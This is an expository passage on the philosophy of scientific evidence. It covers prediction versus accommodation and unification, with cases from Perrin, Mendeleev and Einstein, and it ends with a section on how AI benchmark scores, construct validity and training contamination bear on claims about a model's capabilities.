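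Myrvold argues that Copernicus has an advantage beyond the lower risk of overfitting that comes from having fewer numbers to adjust. The risk of fitting errors shrinks as measurements improve, but the support from a match doesn't. If astronomers could distinguish 1,000 values instead of 100, a match between the two numbers for Mars would multiply the odds by 1,000. Forster, in *Discussion*, replied that Myrvold had captured an important feature of unified theories, but that we should understand its value in terms of aims such as accurate prediction rather than Bayesian confirmation. The two views are compatible for Mars, because a theory that correctly links two quantities also lets astronomers predict one from the other.

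### Coincidence and common origin

In 2004 Marc Lange objected that Myrvold's measure gives credit to hypotheses that explain nothing. He compared Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in separate quanta with the hypothesis that light does not come in quanta but, by coincidence, always behaves as if it did. Both create the same links between the phenomena, but only Einstein's gives those links a common source. In *Unification and Surprise*, Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid take Lange to be objecting that, on Myrvold's account, a scientist could gain support simply by joining two unrelated theories.

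Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, replies with an example in which you receive two identical lists of ten coin tosses. One hypothesis is that someone tossed one fair coin ten times and wrote the results down twice. A second is that someone tossed two fair coins ten times each. A third is that someone tossed two fair coins ten times each and the results happened to match.

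There are 1,024 possible lists of ten tosses. Under the single-coin hypothesis, the first list makes the second certain, so the match makes this hypothesis 1,024 times as probable relative to the two-coin hypothesis. The hypothesis of two coins that happened to match gets the same boost. But two coins match only once in 1,024 times, so this hypothesis started out 1/1,024 as probable as the two-coin hypothesis, and the boost only makes them equally probable. It ends up far less probable than the single-coin hypothesis because it was improbable at the start, so we don't need to add a bonus for explanation to get this result.

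Astronomers met a similar case in 1979, when they found two images of quasars (very bright, distant objects) with the same spectrum. *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification* (Blanchard, 2018) recounts the proposal that both images came from one quasar, whose light had been bent by a massive object in between. In that case the spectra would almost certainly match, whereas two separate quasars would have matched only by an extraordinary coincidence. Astronomers later found a cluster of galaxies in the right place to bend the light, which gave the common origin the separate evidence that Whewell and Mill would have wanted.

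Myrvold's later paper names the two ideas that Lange had separated. In mutual information unification, a hypothesis makes facts informative about one another. In common origin unification, it traces them to one source. The quasar hypothesis does both, but a hypothesis that posits a coincidence does only the first.

In Lange's medical example, a diagnosis gives two symptoms a common origin without making either one evidence for the other. A patient has a rash across the cheeks and an inflammation of the lining of the lungs. Lupus can cause both, but so can two unrelated diseases, one for each symptom. If we already know that the patient has lupus, and lupus causes the two symptoms independently of each other, seeing the rash doesn't make the inflammation any more probable. The same is true if we know that the patient has both of the other diseases. Neither diagnosis links the symptoms, so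 neither gains from unification, yet most people would favour lupus.

Myrvold thinks doctors should favor a diagnosis of lupus only if lupus is more common than the combination of the other two diseases. Suppose each of the three diseases affects one person in 1,000, the other two occur independently, and the symptoms are equally probable on either diagnosis. One person in a million has both of the other diseases, so lupus is 1,000 times as probable. But if lupus affected one person in 100,000 and each of the others affected one in 100, one person in 10,000 would have both, and the diagnosis of two diseases would be ten times as probable. It would then be a mistake to diagnose lupus just because a single explanation seems more satisfying.

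Blanchard agrees that the priors decide such cases but thinks explanation should affect the priors. Lupus explains both symptoms, so we have to suppose only one improbable thing. The rival diagnosis requires two, and neither makes the other more likely. In his view, a hypothesis whose explanations support each other deserves a higher prior. Myrvold accepts that this is often true, but not as a general rule, because many patterns have no common origin. Blanchard is right about why we should usually prefer a single cause, but we shouldn't prefer it when it is rare enough and the separate causes are common enough.

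Castellani and colleagues argue that finding a unified theory can itself be evidence. Scientists who study two very different sets of facts often don't expect any single theory to fit both. If they then find one, the best explanation of this surprise may be that the correct theory is unified, and their failure to find other unified theories makes this one more likely to be correct. The argument explains why conspiracy theories gain no support from connecting many events. People can invent a conspiracy to connect almost any set of events, so finding a conspiracy theory that does so isn't surprising. In physics, it is much harder to judge how surprising a unified theory is, because that depends on how many other theories nobody has thought of. Mill raised the same difficulty about hypotheses we can't conceive.

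### Perrin and the number of molecules

A famous modern case of agreement between different kinds of measurement comes from the French physicist Jean Perrin. He was trying to establish that matter consists of atoms and molecules, which nobody could then see. If it does, a given mass of a gas must contain a definite number of molecules. Perrin's contemporaries defined Avogadro's number as the number of molecules in 32 grams of oxygen.

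In one of his methods, Perrin watched tiny grains of resin suspended in water. The grains settle, but water molecules keep knocking them about, so they thin out gradually with height, as air does in the atmosphere. The heavier the particles, the faster they thin out. At room temperature, the density of oxygen would halve with about every 5.4 km of height. If the density of the grains halves every 0.03 mm, a distance 180 million times smaller, then a grain is 180 million times as heavy as an oxygen molecule, after allowing for the buoyancy of the water. If the grain weighs 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams after that allowance, an oxygen molecule weighs about 5.3 × 10⁻²³ grams, and 32 grams of oxygen contain about 6 × 10²³ molecules.

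A completely different method uses radium, which gives off alpha particles that become helium atoms. Physicists could count the particles one at a time and also measure how much helium gas a sample of radium produced. Dividing the number of atoms by the amount of gas gives Avogadro's number without reference to grains, water or gravity.

In his book *Les Atomes* (1913), Perrin listed thirteen determinations of the number. These are some of his values:

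| What Perrin used | Avogadro's number (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
| How grains thin out with height | 6.8 |
| How far grains wander | 6.9 |
| How fast grains rotate | 6.5 |
| Cloudiness of a fluid near its critical point | 7.5 |
| Spectrum of the radiation from a hot body | 6.4 |
| Helium produced by radium | 6.4 |

Perrin's thirteen values for Avogadro's number all lay between 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. That spread is wide by modern standards but small for such different experiments. Myrvold compares the case to his coin example. If molecules exist, the experiments all measure the same number, whereas if matter is continuous, there is no such number and the agreement would be a coincidence.

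Perrin's thirteen values are not all independent of one another. Several came from the same sort of resin grains, and the calculations from the grains' height and from their wandering both depend on grain size. An error in the size could have pushed both values in the same direction. These two values are closer to each other than to the modern value, so their agreement alone would have made them seem more accurate than they were. The four determinations from radioactivity also shared some measurements.

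It is safer to sort the methods into about six families: gases, grains, scattered light, radiation from hot bodies, charged droplets and radioactivity. Suppose that if there were no molecules, each family after the first would still have had a one in ten chance of giving a value in the same range as the first. The chance of all five doing so would be one in 100,000. Wrongly counting twelve further methods as independent would have made it one in a trillion. Even the more cautious figure makes luck a poor explanation.

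The agreement supports the claim that matter comes in countable pieces of a definite size. It provides little evidence about what the pieces are like inside, which physicists still disagreed about in 1913. A theory can lead to the right number and still be wrong about other things. For example, the wave theory of light gave correct wavelengths, though its supporters were wrong about the ether.

### Does success in one area support a law nobody has tested?

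Scientists who accept a theory usually also rely on consequences of it that nobody has checked. Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, raised a difficulty about this in an exchange with Laudan in *The Monist* in 1971. Laudan had discussed how consilience supports a theory, while Hesse was concerned with whether it also supports the theory's further predictions. Suppose a theory implies three laws and scientists have confirmed two of them. This supports the theory, but how much does it support the untested law?

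When a theory explains three laws, establishing two of them can greatly raise the probability of the third. Suppose the theory has a probability of 0.10 and makes all three laws certain, and that if it is false, each law has a probability of 0.2, independently of the others. At the start, the third law has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.28. Once scientists have established the other two laws, the theory has a probability of 0.74, and the third law has a probability of 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.2, or 0.79.

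We can now replace the theory with what Lange called an arbitrary conjunction, here a list of three unrelated laws, say about how light bends in glass, how peas inherit their colour and how fast stones fall. If each law starts with a probability of 0.28, the probability that all three are true is 0.28 × 0.28 × 0.28, or about 0.022. If scientists establish the first two, the probability of the whole list rises to 0.28, almost thirteen times what it was. But the law about falling stones still has a probability of 0.28.

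The list gained support only because two of the three ways it could have been wrong have been ruled out. The two tested laws gave no support to the untested one, although the list implies all three just as the theory does. So a theory's success with other laws doesn't support a given law merely because the theory implies it.

Someone who cares mainly about the theory could reply that a law that follows from a theory must be at least as probable as the theory. If consilience raises a theory's probability to 0.74, every law it implies, tested or not, has a probability of at least 0.74. That is correct, but for the list the same rule guarantees only a probability of 0.28, which the untested law already had. Confirming a theory helps its untested laws in this way only if the theory becomes more probable than those laws already were.

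We now have to explain why the theory deserved a probability of 0.10 when the list deserved only 0.022. We gave the theory more because we assumed that its laws might be true together for a single reason. Hesse's answer in *The Structure of Scientific Inference* (1974) was that support passes between laws when the things they describe are relevantly alike. Planets, moons and falling stones are all bodies with mass, so success with planets and moons is a reason to expect the same law to hold for stones. In *Unification*, Votsis (2015) bases a measure of unification on the related idea that the parts of a unified hypothesis are connected, so that support for one also supports another.

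Hesse's condition seems right, but it is hard to apply before the theory has succeeded. Before Newton, for example, it was hard to see that tides and orbits were alike. Scientists may therefore have to rely partly on the theory to judge which facts are alike, and if the theory is wrong, they could misjudge that too.

### When varied evidence confirms less

Two tests with different instruments are not always better than two tests with the same one, although the argument so far suggests they should be. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) for cases where the instruments may be unreliable.

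In a simple version of their model, an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case its results are always correct. Otherwise its results are random, and 20% of them are positive whatever the truth is. The hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.10, and two tests of it are both positive. The table compares using one instrument for both tests with using a separate instrument for each.

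| | Chance of two positive results if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One instrument, used twice** | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.232 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 | 0.45 |
| **Two instruments** | (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2)² = 0.130 | (0.8 × 0.2)² = 0.026 | 0.36 |

The single instrument gives more support because its second positive result is also evidence that the instrument works. An unreliable instrument, which gives results at random, would rarely give two positives, so both results become more credible. With two instruments, we have to judge the reliability of each separately. In this version of the model, repeating the test is better whenever a single test of a true hypothesis would come out positive less than half the time. Here the figure is 36%. If unreliable instruments gave positive results half the time, it would be 60%, and using two instruments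 would be better.

François Claveau replied in 2013 that unreliable sources often don't answer at random, but may be biased and make the same mistake every time. Suppose that 20% of unreliable instruments are stuck on "yes" and the rest are stuck on "no". A second "yes" from the same instrument then adds no information, and the probability of the hypothesis reaches only 0.20, while a "yes" from each of two instruments still raises it to 0.36. Claveau concluded that varied evidence is better when sources are biased like this, at least when comparing completely independent sources with completely dependent ones. He found that more independence does not always mean more support between those extremes. In 2019 he and Olivier Grenier reported exceptions in more circumstances, including some where the sources are probably reliable.

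The calculation that gave 0.74 assumed that the facts were correctly reported, so these results don't undermine it. But they do mean that someone choosing between repeating a test and trying a new one has to consider how the test is likely to go wrong. Repeating a test can expose an instrument that gives random results. But if Perrin had been wrong about the size of his grains, counting the same grains again would have repeated the mistake, while comparing his result with the one from radium could have revealed it.

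## How have scientists weighed prediction and unification in practice?

Philosophers on both sides of these disputes appeal to the history of science. History can show which evidence persuaded scientists, but not whether it should have. Even if nineteenth-century chemists valued predictions above everything else, for example, they may have been wrong to do so.

It is difficult to find out what persuaded scientists because, as Douglas and Magnus observe, in many famous cases a theory made a stunning prediction and also explained known facts elegantly, so either success could have won them over. Stephen Brush, a historian of science at the University of Maryland, looked for the answer in what scientists wrote at the time. In *Dynamics of Theory Change* (1995), he asked whether scientists give more weight to successful predictions of new facts than to deductions of known ones, other things being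 equal.

Brush searched papers and textbooks for the reasons scientists gave. *Why was Relativity Accepted?* (1999) treats published works as a first approximation to the views of a scientific community, and letters and interviews as a second. Brush complains that many historians offer neither kind of evidence and assume that an experiment that now seems to confirm a theory must have persuaded people at the time.

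Historians often find little evidence of why scientists accepted a theory. Brush tabulated studies of how relativity was received in nine countries. The studies counted 137 supporters but gave reasons for only 26. Seven liked the mathematics, six hoped for a more unified physics, and six cited the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which had failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether. Two cited Mercury's orbit and one cited the bending of starlight, although according to some of the studies, the starlight result had swayed scientists generally.

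Physicists also use the word "prediction" for any consequence of a theory, including facts they already knew. Brush therefore counted a statement as support for predictivism only if the writer at least implied that it mattered whether the prediction came before the fact was known.

### The bright spot in the shadow

In 1819 the French Academy of Sciences gave Fresnel its prize for an essay on diffraction, the spreading of light around obstacles. One of the judges, Siméon-Denis Poisson, had derived a consequence of Fresnel's wave theory that Fresnel had missed and that seemed absurd. If light from a small hole falls on an opaque disc, a bright spot should appear at the center of the shadow. Every point on the disc's edge is equally far from that center, so the waves that bend around it arrive there in step and reinforce one another. Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

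Worrall studied the Academy's reports and found no sign that Fresnel's successful prediction of a bright spot in the centre of a disc's shadow impressed the judges more than his explanation of the fringes beside a straight edge, which had been known for decades. *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table* calls Worrall's study convincing and adds that the judges, if anything, praised the explanation of the fringes more. Douglas and Magnus list Giere as reading the episode the other way. The reports record the views of only a few judges, and at least one of them, Poisson, went on disputing Fresnel's theory.

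### Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight

General relativity allows a more direct comparison, because it explained one known fact and predicted a new one. The known fact was the drift of Mercury's perihelion, which Le Verrier had reported in 1859. According to the University of Central Florida's *Black Holes and Curved Spacetime*, Einstein's theory implied an extra advance of 43 arcseconds (each 1/3,600 of a degree) per century, very close to the observed discrepancy.

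The new fact that Einstein's theory predicted was that starlight bends by 1.75 arcseconds as it passes the sun's edge. *Einstein's Attitude Towards Experiments* notes that this was twice the figure from his earlier theory. In 1919 British astronomers photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse and announced that he was right.

According to Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, general relativity was already prominent by 1919 because it explained Mercury's orbit. The eclipse made Einstein famous, but acceptance of the theory took longer. Most astronomers had accepted it by 1930, according to an American Physical Society account, because of Mercury's orbit, a second eclipse measurement and reports of gravitational redshift, the lengthening of light's wavelength as it leaves a massive body.

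Brush found that in the first two or three years after the eclipse, most physicists who commented in print thought the starlight result and Mercury's orbit were equally strong evidence. Those who preferred the starlight result thought the measurements were more definitive, and did not mention that the prediction had come first. Over the next two decades, experts came to see Mercury's orbit as the stronger evidence. In the technical literature after 1923, Brush found only one physicist, Richard Tolman, who explicitly gave extra credit for novelty. Brush also cites an astronomer, Donald Menzel, who did so in 1929.

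Brush also argues that an old fact might be better evidence than a new one, because other theorists have already had time to try to explain it. They spent more than fifty years trying to explain Mercury's drift without Einstein's theory, and managed it only by making implausible assumptions. In 1894, for example, the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with a power of the distance very slightly greater than 2. Mercury goes around the sun about 415 times a century, so its perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the sun, has to advance by about an extra 0.10 arcseconds per orbit. A power of 2 + d moves the perihelion forward by roughly 648,000 × d arcseconds per orbit, which makes d about 0.00000016. But the same power would make the nearest point of the moon's orbit advance by an extra 139 arcseconds or so per century, and studies of the moon soon ruled that out.

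Suppose there was a 50% chance that a good alternative explanation of Mercury's drift existed, and that if it did, each decade of searching had a 50% chance of finding it. After five decades without success, the probability that one exists falls to about 3%. In 1919 hardly anyone had looked for other explanations of the bending of starlight, so the probability that one existed there would still have been 50%. About ten years passed before the astronomer Robert Trumpler could plausibly write that no other theory accounted for the measured values.

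Brush admits that the comparison has a weakness, because the Mercury data were more accurate and the calculation tested a deeper part of the theory. Novelty may still have counted for something, even though it did not outweigh these advantages.

Mercury's orbit may not even have been use-novel. John Earman and Clark Glymour found a 1915 letter from Einstein to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that strongly suggests Einstein used the orbit in choosing his equations, although Zahar had earlier said he did not. Einstein's use of the orbit can't explain how other scientists reacted, since only he and Sommerfeld knew about it. Worrall's test is whether a theory has a free parameter for the evidence to fix, and he holds that general relativity had none for Mercury.

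Brush thinks the main benefit of predicting the bending was publicity. It led astronomers to look for an effect they might otherwise have ignored and forced physicists to take the theory seriously. But it also let observers know in advance what they were supposed to find. Heber Curtis, an American astronomer who disliked relativity, had one photographic plate from a 1918 eclipse that agreed very well with Einstein's prediction. He averaged it with a plate that showed no bending and concluded that Einstein was wrong. Eddington, who led one of the 1919 expeditions, already believed the theory, and critics have accused him of the opposite bias.

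### Mendeleev's missing elements

Brush reached similar conclusions about several other theories, including big bang cosmology, but in 1996 he reported an exception in chemistry. In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements, more than 60 of them, by atomic weight and found that similar properties recurred at intervals. Where the pattern required an element that nobody had found, he left a gap. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, give the atomic weights that he pencilled in for three of them:

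| Element | Mendeleev's value in 1869 | Later value | Year of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gallium** | 68 | 69.2 | 1875 |
| **Scandium** | 45 | 44.6 | 1879 |
| **Germanium** | 70 | 72 | 1886 |

In the popular account, chemists were unimpressed until the first of these elements was discovered. The philosopher Peter Lipton wrote that "sixty accommodations paled next to two predictions", and pointed to the Davy Medal that the Royal Society gave Mendeleev in 1882. Maher had argued similarly. Gallium and scandium raised the number of elements that fitted the table from 62 to 64, which seems too small an increase to explain why chemists became so much more confident about germanium. Maher concluded that they must have been impressed that Mendeleev had predicted the two new elements.

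Scerri and Worrall reply that there is no real sign that attitudes changed suddenly. Mendeleev's 1869 paper already contained the predictions, and a German translation appeared immediately, which was unusual for Russian science. They think chemists accepted the table gradually, and that its success with known elements, including corrections to their atomic weights, mattered as much as its predictions of new ones. The medal is poor evidence for Lipton's view because, as Scerri points out, the citation did not mention the predictions, and Mendeleev shared the medal with the German chemist Lothar Meyer, who had made no significant predictions.

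Scerri and Worrall attach particular importance to argon, an unexpected, unreactive gas that had no place in the periodic table until chemists eventually added a new column for it and its relatives. But argon was discovered only in 1894, so it cannot explain why chemists had come to trust the table in the 1870s and 1880s.

By contrast, Kragh (2011) found in *The Periodic Table in a National Context* that chemists in Denmark were drawn to the periodic system mainly by its predictions of new elements. So the predictions probably did matter, though more gradually than Lipton and Maher supposed, and perhaps more in some countries than in others.

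Chemists had less reason to be impressed by Mendeleev's predictions if someone could have made the same ones without his table. Earlier chemists had noticed triads, groups of three similar elements in which the middle one has roughly the average atomic weight of the other two. For example, the weights of lithium (7) and potassium (39) average 23, the weight of sodium. The same rule puts an element with a weight of about 71 between aluminium (27) and indium (115), which is close to the weight of gallium. Akeroyd (2010), in *The philosophical significance of Mendeleev's successful predictions of the properties of gallium*, presents evidence that the discoverer of gallium, and a chemist who worked on scandium, had used triads to predict that these elements might exist. If so, the discovery of these elements gave less reason to prefer Mendeleev's system to the older one.

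According to the Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*, Lars Fredrik Nilson had never heard of Mendeleev when he discovered scandium, so he did not shape his measurements to fit the periodic table. A fair count of Mendeleev's predictions must also include the failures, such as the elements lighter than hydrogen that he predicted late in life.

*Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table* argues that the new elements counted for more than the known ones because they showed that the pattern was real. Someone with enough ingenuity might force 62 known elements into a neat arrangement, but they could not make undiscovered elements fit its gaps. This view, called weak predictivism, connects prediction with unification because the predictions supported the claim that the known elements belonged together.

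Brush later extended his survey to natural selection, quantum mechanics and other cases in *Making 20th Century Science* (Oxford University Press). According to the book's description, scientists generally accept theories for a combination of successful predictions and better explanations of old facts.

### Do lay people favour predictions?

Scerri and Worrall accept that predictions have a special psychological effect, and that people outside a field can easily feel it. Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado (2023), in *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?*, tested whether ordinary people favour predictions. They recruited 101 native English speakers online and told them about a patient who sees two doctors. One doctor hears the patient's symptoms, diagnoses "Ebrosis" and correctly predicts that tests 2, 7 and 11 out of a routine set of 20 will come back positive. The other hears the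 same symptoms but sees the test results before diagnosing "Morinus" (both diseases are fictitious). The predicting doctor came first for half the participants and second for the rest. Participants rated the probability of each diagnosis and the reliability of each doctor from 0 to 100.

On average, participants gave the predicted diagnosis a higher probability, but the evidence for this was weak. If people had no preference, a difference this large would arise about 7% of the time by one statistical test and 2% by another. The preference for the doctor who predicted was clearer (0.3% by both tests).

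When the participants explained their probabilities, 29 favoured the prediction, 13 favoured the other diagnosis and 59 had no preference. Many of those who favoured the prediction said it showed that the doctor was knowledgeable or trustworthy, which is roughly Maher's argument about the coin-caller. Some who favoured the other diagnosis worried that the predicting doctor was only looking for confirmation. Their worry was partly a misunderstanding, because neither doctor chose the tests.

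The 59 who had no preference were not necessarily mistaken. The story leaves open whether Morinus would produce the same three results, and if it would, no one could tell from the results alone which disease the patient has.

### Darwin's argument from known facts

Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) relied mainly on facts that naturalists already knew about fossils, embryos, useless organs, the breeding of pigeons and the geography of plants and animals. For instance, the Galápagos Islands resemble the Cape Verde Islands in soil and climate, but the Galápagos animals resemble those of South America, while the Cape Verde animals resemble those of Africa. This is puzzling if each species was made separately to suit its surroundings, but makes sense if the islands' animals descend from migrants from the nearest continent.

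In a later edition, Darwin defended this way of arguing. He thought a false theory could hardly explain so many large classes of facts, and he noted that physicists had supported the wave theory of light in the same way. Perhaps surprisingly, Whewell had told Darwin in 1860 that he was not yet a convert.

Most British naturalists came to accept common descent within about fifteen years. Many doubted for much longer that natural selection was its main cause, and biologists did not broadly agree that it was until the 1930s and 1940s. The rival explanations help account for this difference. Separate creation gave no reason to expect the pattern on the islands, but people who believed that animals inherit improvements their parents acquired in life could explain it as well as Darwin could. The many kinds of fact were therefore strong evidence for common descent but much weaker evidence of its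 cause.

Darwin did make predictions. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar that keeps its nectar at the bottom of a tube almost 30 cm long, and inferred that there must be a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. Entomologists described one in 1903, when hardly any biologists still doubted common descent. Larger predictions, such as the evolution of new species, can take more than a lifetime to test. Brush notes that Popper once declared Darwinian evolution unscientific by his own standard, but later changed his mind.

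### One method, two planets

Le Verrier used the same reasoning to predict both Neptune and Vulcan. In 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had calculated. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed one or more unseen bodies inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor then reported seeing a dark spot cross the sun that spring. Le Verrier believed him and calculated an orbit for Vulcan. Astronomers searched for the planet for decades, and two experienced observers thought they had seen it during an eclipse in 1878, but nobody could confirm any sightings.

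The discovery of Neptune was a good reason to try the method again, but not to believe in Vulcan without seeing it. Worrall's account of evidence, as *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table* reports it, fits both cases. Le Verrier had used the motion of Uranus to adjust his assumption about the number of planets, so that motion did not support Newton's theory. The sighting of Neptune did support the theory, because nobody had used it to make the adjustment. Vulcan never provided support of this kind.

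### False theories that predicted well

Even the prediction of Neptune was only partly right. Le Verrier's final orbit put the planet at an average of about 36 times the earth's distance from the sun, but the true figure is about 30. He still got its direction right because his orbit was elongated and ran closer to the real one in the years leading up to the discovery.

Errors like this matter to the dispute over scientific realism, the view that our best theories are at least approximately true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, realists argue that a long record of successful novel predictions would be a miracle if a theory were not at least roughly true. Their opponents reply that false theories have had such successes too, and one of their examples is Kepler's account of what moves the planets. In 1596 he proposed that a power in the sun drives the planets around, and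 he later concluded that the sun must rotate and sweep them along with it. Astronomers soon saw sunspots moving across the sun's face, which showed that it does rotate, but the sweeping force he proposed does not exist.

Ptolemy took over epicycles from earlier Greek astronomers, who had used them to explain why planets sometimes move backwards. These circles also explain why Mars looks brightest when it moves backwards, because they bring it closest to the earth at that time.

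Selective realists reply that the parts of a theory responsible for its successes tend to survive. They can say that Ptolemy was right about how Mars moves relative to the earth, and that physicists kept the wave theory's equations after they abandoned the ether. Mill had already singled out the ether as the unsupported part of the wave theory, so scientists and philosophers can sometimes identify the weak part in advance.

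Kepler's prediction is harder to explain this way. Later astronomers kept the idea that the sun acts on the planets, but they abandoned the sweeping force from which Kepler inferred the sun's rotation. Another realist response, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Leconte, is that successful prediction shows that some part of a theory is true but not which part. This claim is easier to defend, but it does little to help a scientist decide what else to infer from the theory.

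### String theory, a unification without decisive tests

String theory treats the fundamental particles as vibrations of tiny strings and aims to describe gravity and the other forces in one theory. According to Rickles (2010), in *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory*, it unifies what physicists already know very well, but its distinctive predictions concern scales far beyond any conceivable experiment.

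Physicists first developed string theory to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and were troubled because it implied a massless particle that did not belong there. In the 1970s several of them realised that a quantum theory of gravity needs such a particle. They changed the tension of the strings, which was a free parameter, and applied the theory to gravity instead. Since nobody had put the particle in to explain gravity, this looks like Whewell's consilience, though Rickles thinks we should regard the adjusted theory as a new one.

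Other parts of the theory depend on fitting. It requires ten dimensions, so physicists suppose that six are curled up too small to notice, and they choose their shape to match the observed world as closely as possible. Because they can search through an enormous number of candidate shapes, a match found this way gives the theory much less support than the unexpected particle does.

Rickles suggests that many string theorists instead trust the theory because it keeps leading to correct and surprising mathematics. In 1991 physicists used mirror symmetry, a relation between pairs of these curled-up shapes, to calculate how many curves of a certain kind lie on one of them, and got 317,206,375. Two mathematicians using another method had got 2,682,549,425, but after they fixed an error in their computer program, their figure matched the physicists'.

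Rickles defends string theory's successful calculation of the number of curves as evidence for the physical theory, but admits that answering the objections requires substantial philosophical commitments. The number of curves would be the same in a universe without strings, so the calculation directly supports only the mathematics.

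## What does a test score show about what an AI system can do?

The usual evidence that an AI system can do something is its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Like Mercury's drift, a score can have several explanations. One well-known benchmark, GSM8K, consists of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, which OpenAI released in 2021. Someone who hears that a system got 90% on such problems might conclude any of the following:

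- It would get about 90% if it took the same test again.
- It can solve arithmetic word problems at this level.
- It can reason mathematically.

The score is strong evidence for the first claim, provided that nothing about the test changes. The second claim goes beyond the problems on the test. With only 100 problems, the system's true rate of success on such problems could easily be anywhere from 84% to 96%. The problems must also be typical. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good result doesn't show how a system would do with larger numbers. The third claim needs a reason to think that word problems and the rest of mathematics depend on the same ability. Without one, success on word problems doesn't support the claim about the rest of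 mathematics, just as confirming two of the three unrelated laws did nothing to support the third.

### What it means to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do whatever it would reliably succeed at if it "tried". They take no position on whether models are agents. To explain what the definition has to cover, they imagine a man called Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries.

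If Kevin judges one vase correctly, he may have been lucky, so we would want to see him judge many correctly. How many depends on what is at stake. For a harmful capability, such as producing hate speech, a single success might be enough to worry us.

Kevin might also have the skill and still fail, for example because the light is poor. For a language model, the equivalent of poor light is often the prompt, the text that sets it a task. Rewording the prompt can change the results a great deal without changing the model, so a failure does not show that the model lacks the capability.

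Finally, Kevin might get every vase right without being able to detect forgeries. He may have memorised these particular vases, or he may be sorting them by condition, and the forgeries happen to be the shabby ones. Harding and Sharadin report a real case, which McCoy and colleagues found in BERT, an early language model. BERT did well on tests of whether one statement follows from others, largely because it accepted any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped on examples where this rule gives the wrong answer.

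The definition also requires us to decide what counts as the model. A language model's core is a mathematical function that gives a score to each possible next piece of text. Developers surround it with instructions, filters and other software. Harding and Sharadin treat these as conditions of the test, like the lighting in Kevin's room, but they consider this choice largely a matter of convention. If a piece of software stays the same in every evaluation, it makes sense to count it as part of the model.

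### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

A benchmark has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. In Kevin's case, a test that used only vases from another dynasty would have low construct validity unless those vases were much like Ming ones.

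Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, all from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 78% defined what they were trying to measure, but the reviewers considered almost half of those definitions contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 papers that were reviewed twice. Even so, many benchmark papers leave readers to assume that the tasks measure the ability named in the title.

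### Fitting the system and fitting the hypothesis

Either an AI system or a hypothesis about it can be fitted to a benchmark, and the two cases call for different remedies. A developer may have trained the system on the questions or answers, which is called contamination. An evaluator may have shaped the hypothesis to match scores that are already known.

For example, suppose a system has a true success rate of 70% on each of 20 topics, and a test has 25 questions on each. The system has about an 85% chance of scoring 84% or more on at least one topic by luck. An evaluator who looks through the results and announces that the system is especially good at that topic has fitted the hypothesis to the scores, even if the system never saw the questions in training. Conversely, an evaluator might correctly predict a high score on a test whose answers were in the training data, but the system might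 still be unable to do the tasks.

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, focus on how developers fit the system, starting from White's version of the distinction between accommodation and prediction. White described theorists as selecting theories from a shelf rather than moulding them. Pizzochero and Ratti think this describes training well, since training selects one setting of a model's internal numbers from all the possible settings. They define a correct output as an accommodation if training selected the model to give that output for that input, and as a prediction if it did not.

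Pizzochero and Ratti think that not every correct answer to a new question is a prediction, because training selects a model for the patterns it captures and not for its answers to individual inputs. They illustrate this with a network they trained to recognise breast cancer in images of lymph node tissue from one Dutch hospital. On new images from the same hospital, the network gave a random cancerous image a higher probability of cancer than a random healthy one 98% of the time. On 34,904 images from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently, it did so 94% of the time.

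New images from the first hospital contain the same cancer patterns and the same hospital-specific stain patterns as the training images, so Pizzochero and Ratti count correct answers on them as accommodations. Images from the second hospital share only the cancer patterns, so correct answers on them are part accommodation and part prediction. A pure prediction would require an image that shared no patterns with the training data, and a correct answer on such an image would only be luck.

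They also try to measure where an output falls between these extremes, using a score from 0 for pure accommodation to 1 for pure prediction. The score depends on how far an input lies from the most similar training inputs in the network's internal representation. Using the ten nearest training images, the median score was 0.11 for images from the second hospital that the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. They got a similar result with a much larger model that fills in missing parts of proteins, where the median was 0.17 for correct answers about proteins that entered a database five years after the model's training data ended. They conclude that most successful outputs are much closer to accommodation than to prediction, and that models are most likely to fail where a success would be most like a prediction.

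The score is hard to interpret because the network determines which images count as similar. A network that had learned exactly what cancer looks like, and ignored the stain, would place cancerous images from any hospital close together, so its correct answers would look like accommodations. This does not affect Pizzochero and Ratti's main advice to look for success when the inputs change. A network that relied on the first hospital's stain could have done just as well on new images from that hospital, but would probably have done badly on images from the second.

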